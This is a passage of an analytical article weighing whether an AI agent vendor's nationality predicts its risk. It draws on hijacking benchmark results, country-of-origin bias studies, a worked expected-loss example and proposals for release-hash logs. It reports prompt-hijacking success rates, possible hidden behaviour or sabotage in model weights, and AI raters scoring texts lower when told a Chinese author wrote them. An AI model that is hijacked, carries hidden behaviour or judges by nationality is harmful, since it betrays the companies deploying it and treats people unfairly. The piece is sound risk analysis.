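| Grok 4.7 | xAI (US) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google (US) | 62.8% |

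American models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, and Google's alone from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer who knows only that a model is American can predict almost nothing about its score. The open-weight models came from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If Chinese origin had caused their poor scores, Nvidia's model should have scored better than the others.

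Small differences in the table mean little because the measurements are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also depends on which risk is measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against hijacking, while attackers given 15 attempts got through to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, which tested 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron (11.4%).

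Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also building more benchmarks with Nvidia, but it ranked Nvidia's model last on two tests, which is mildly reassuring about its independence.

### How a country label changes people's judgement

People respond to a product's country of origin even when the product is the same. In 1965 the marketing researcher Robert Schooler gave students in Guatemala identical samples of juice and cloth, labelled as coming from Mexico or different Central American countries. The students' ratings varied with the label. Later researchers did similar studies with cars, clothes and electronics, and generally found that the label affects judgements of quality more than intentions to buy.

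Experts are also influenced by a product's country of origin. In a 1994 experiment, the marketing scholar Durairaj Maheswaran found that novices relied on the country regardless of what else they knew about a product, while experts relied on it mainly when the other information was ambiguous. Information about an agent's security is nearly always ambiguous, so a vendor's nationality probably influences experienced reviewers too.

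Asking an AI model to compare the vendors may not help. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had four models judge thousands of short texts. The models largely agreed with each other when they were not told who the author was, but all four, including DeepSeek's, gave the same texts lower ratings when told that a Chinese person had written them.

These experiments suggest that a justified worry about one danger spreads to others, as in Lutnick's step from DeepSeek's test scores to "foreign AI." A company can guard against this during a pilot by hiding the model's name from the volunteers, as the contest organizers did, and by considering legal risks separately from test results. A country label may still be useful for judging legal risks, because an agent, unlike juice from El Salvador, may be subject to a secret order.

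### Four dangers, and what origin says about each

Much of the disagreement disappears once the dangers are separated, because each depends on the country of a different party.

| Danger | Whose country matters | How much it helps prediction | What reduces the danger without an origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | The inference host and its owner | A lot | Running the model in-house |
| Forced update | The harness vendor and its owner | A fair amount | Company-controlled updates and an outside sandbox |
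| Hidden behaviour in the weights | The model's developer | A little | Scans of open weights, tests, code review |
| Plain weakness | Nobody's | Hardly at all | Tests of the exact model and harness |

For data access, origin is the right thing to look at, because the state that governs the host or its owner can demand the text of every session. Storing the data in Frankfurt doesn't rule out American demands if an American company controls the servers. Every host is subject to some government, so the buyer has to ask which government would want its particular data and what that government could do with it, and the answers will be different for a jet-engine maker than for a bakery.

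The risk of a forced update also depends on law, since a state can order a vendor to change its program as well as to hand over data. The American government tried something close to this in 2016, when it sought to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone. Nobody has publicly shown a state ordering an agent vendor to attack a customer through an update, so a vendor's nationality indicates what is possible, not what usually happens. The relevant vendor is the one that supplies the harness, because the harness is the program that gets updated. A company that runs Codex with a Qwen model is therefore exposed to forced updates from an American vendor, not from Qwen's Chinese developer.

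A developer's country does predict some hidden behaviour in a model's weights. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. China's content rules produced this trait, so a buyer could have predicted it from the developer's country. CrowdStrike's tests of code for Tibetan customers suggest that such training may have side effects on programming. No case of deliberate sabotage has been proven in a model from any country, so there is no data for estimating its rate.

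Ordinary weaknesses include gullibility, cheating and careless security at the vendor. In both the contest and the tracker, differences within the United States were far larger than the difference between the American and Chinese averages. Test results for a specific version are available and are much better evidence of risk than the vendor's nationality.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between a vendor from country A and one from country B. The company thinks that state-directed harm has a 0.5% chance each year with A and 0.1% with B. Ordinary compromise, such as a stolen publishing key, has a 2% chance with either. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

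Adding the two dangers gives 2.5% a year for A and 2.1% for B. By this count, nationality hardly matters. A is about a fifth more likely to cause trouble, but a modest difference in how well the vendors protect their publishing keys would outweigh that.

Now suppose that state-directed harm costs 50 times as much as an ordinary compromise, because a state might take everything or strike during a war. If an ordinary compromise costs one unit, the expected losses per hundred years are:

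- A: 0.5 × 50 + 2 × 1 = 27
- B: 0.1 × 50 + 2 × 1 = 7

A now costs almost four times as much as B. If an ordinary compromise costs $1 million, the expected cost is $270,000 a year for A and $70,000 for B. Nearly all of A's total comes from an event that probably would not occur in any given decade.

The conclusion depends on the multiplier of 50, so both sides of the debate can be right about different buyers. A defence ministry might think 50 is too low. A foreign state would probably have little interest in a chain of hairdressers, for which a multiplier of 5 may be too high. At 5, the losses are 4.5 and 2.5, or $45,000 and $25,000 a year, and B would lose its advantage if its ordinary risk were 4% instead of 2%. At 50, B's ordinary risk would have to reach 22%.

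Containment can also reduce expected loss. If running A's model in-house cut the chance of state-directed harm from 0.5% to 0.2%, A's expected loss at a multiplier of 50 would fall from 27 to 12. That is still more than B's 7, but the gap would shrink by three quarters without excluding either vendor.

### What exclusion costs

A company that excludes Chinese vendors usually gives up little quality, because the strongest models are American. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in overall ability to a model OpenAI released in December 2025. On the narrow hacking tasks that UK AISI uses, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released only four months before it.

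Price is a bigger loss for some buyers who exclude Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A company running millions of simple requests, as Airbnb and DoorDash do, could notice the difference, but it might be too small to matter to a software firm with 30 developers.

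In the worked example, choosing B over A is worth $200,000 a year if the multiplier is 50 and $20,000 if it is 5. If A's model saved the company $100,000 a year, excluding A would make sense at a multiplier of 50 but waste money at 5.

Rules based on a vendor's nationality do the most harm to companies that want to keep their source code in-house. These companies need an open-weight model, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable one available when it came out. If a rule forbids GLM-5.2, a company can use a weaker American open model, but that may also be less secure, since Nemotron's results show that an American open model can be very easy to hijack. The company can instead send its code to an outside host, which then gets the data access that self-hosting was meant to prevent.

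Excluding vendors by country also leaves a company with fewer jurisdictions to fall back on if an export-control order cuts off its approved models.

### What evidence would settle the matter

The question about plain weakness can be answered now. CAISI had versions of American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which it used to measure their hacking ability. Running the hijacking tests on those versions, and on the Chinese models with comparable filters added, would show how much of the gap comes from the models rather than the filters. The comparison should include American open-weight models, use attacks written for each model and cover many malicious goals instead of just one. The results would be more convincing if testers from a third country, such as Japan or Brazil, repeated the tests.

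State-directed harm is much harder to measure. Suppose researchers watched 20 vendors from country A for five years, or 100 vendor-years. At the invented rate of 0.5% a year, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no cases. At 0.1%, the chance would be 90%, so seeing none would hardly distinguish the two countries. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 vendor-years without a case. Even that assumes every case comes to light, and the Crypto AG case stayed hidden for decades.

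A single piece of evidence could still change minds. A leaked order, a defector with documents or a forensic analysis of an update sent to one customer would prove that the danger is real for a given country. A Chinese vendor that publicly refused a government demand and stayed in business could provide evidence to the contrary.

Vendors could also make some secret government demands detectable. A vendor can publish the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can alter, and the customer's installer can refuse any version that isn't in it. A government could still order a malicious release, but the vendor would have to publish its hash, and any customer or researcher could see it and look for the file. Buyers could ask this of vendors from any country, and a refusal would be more informative than the vendor's nationality.
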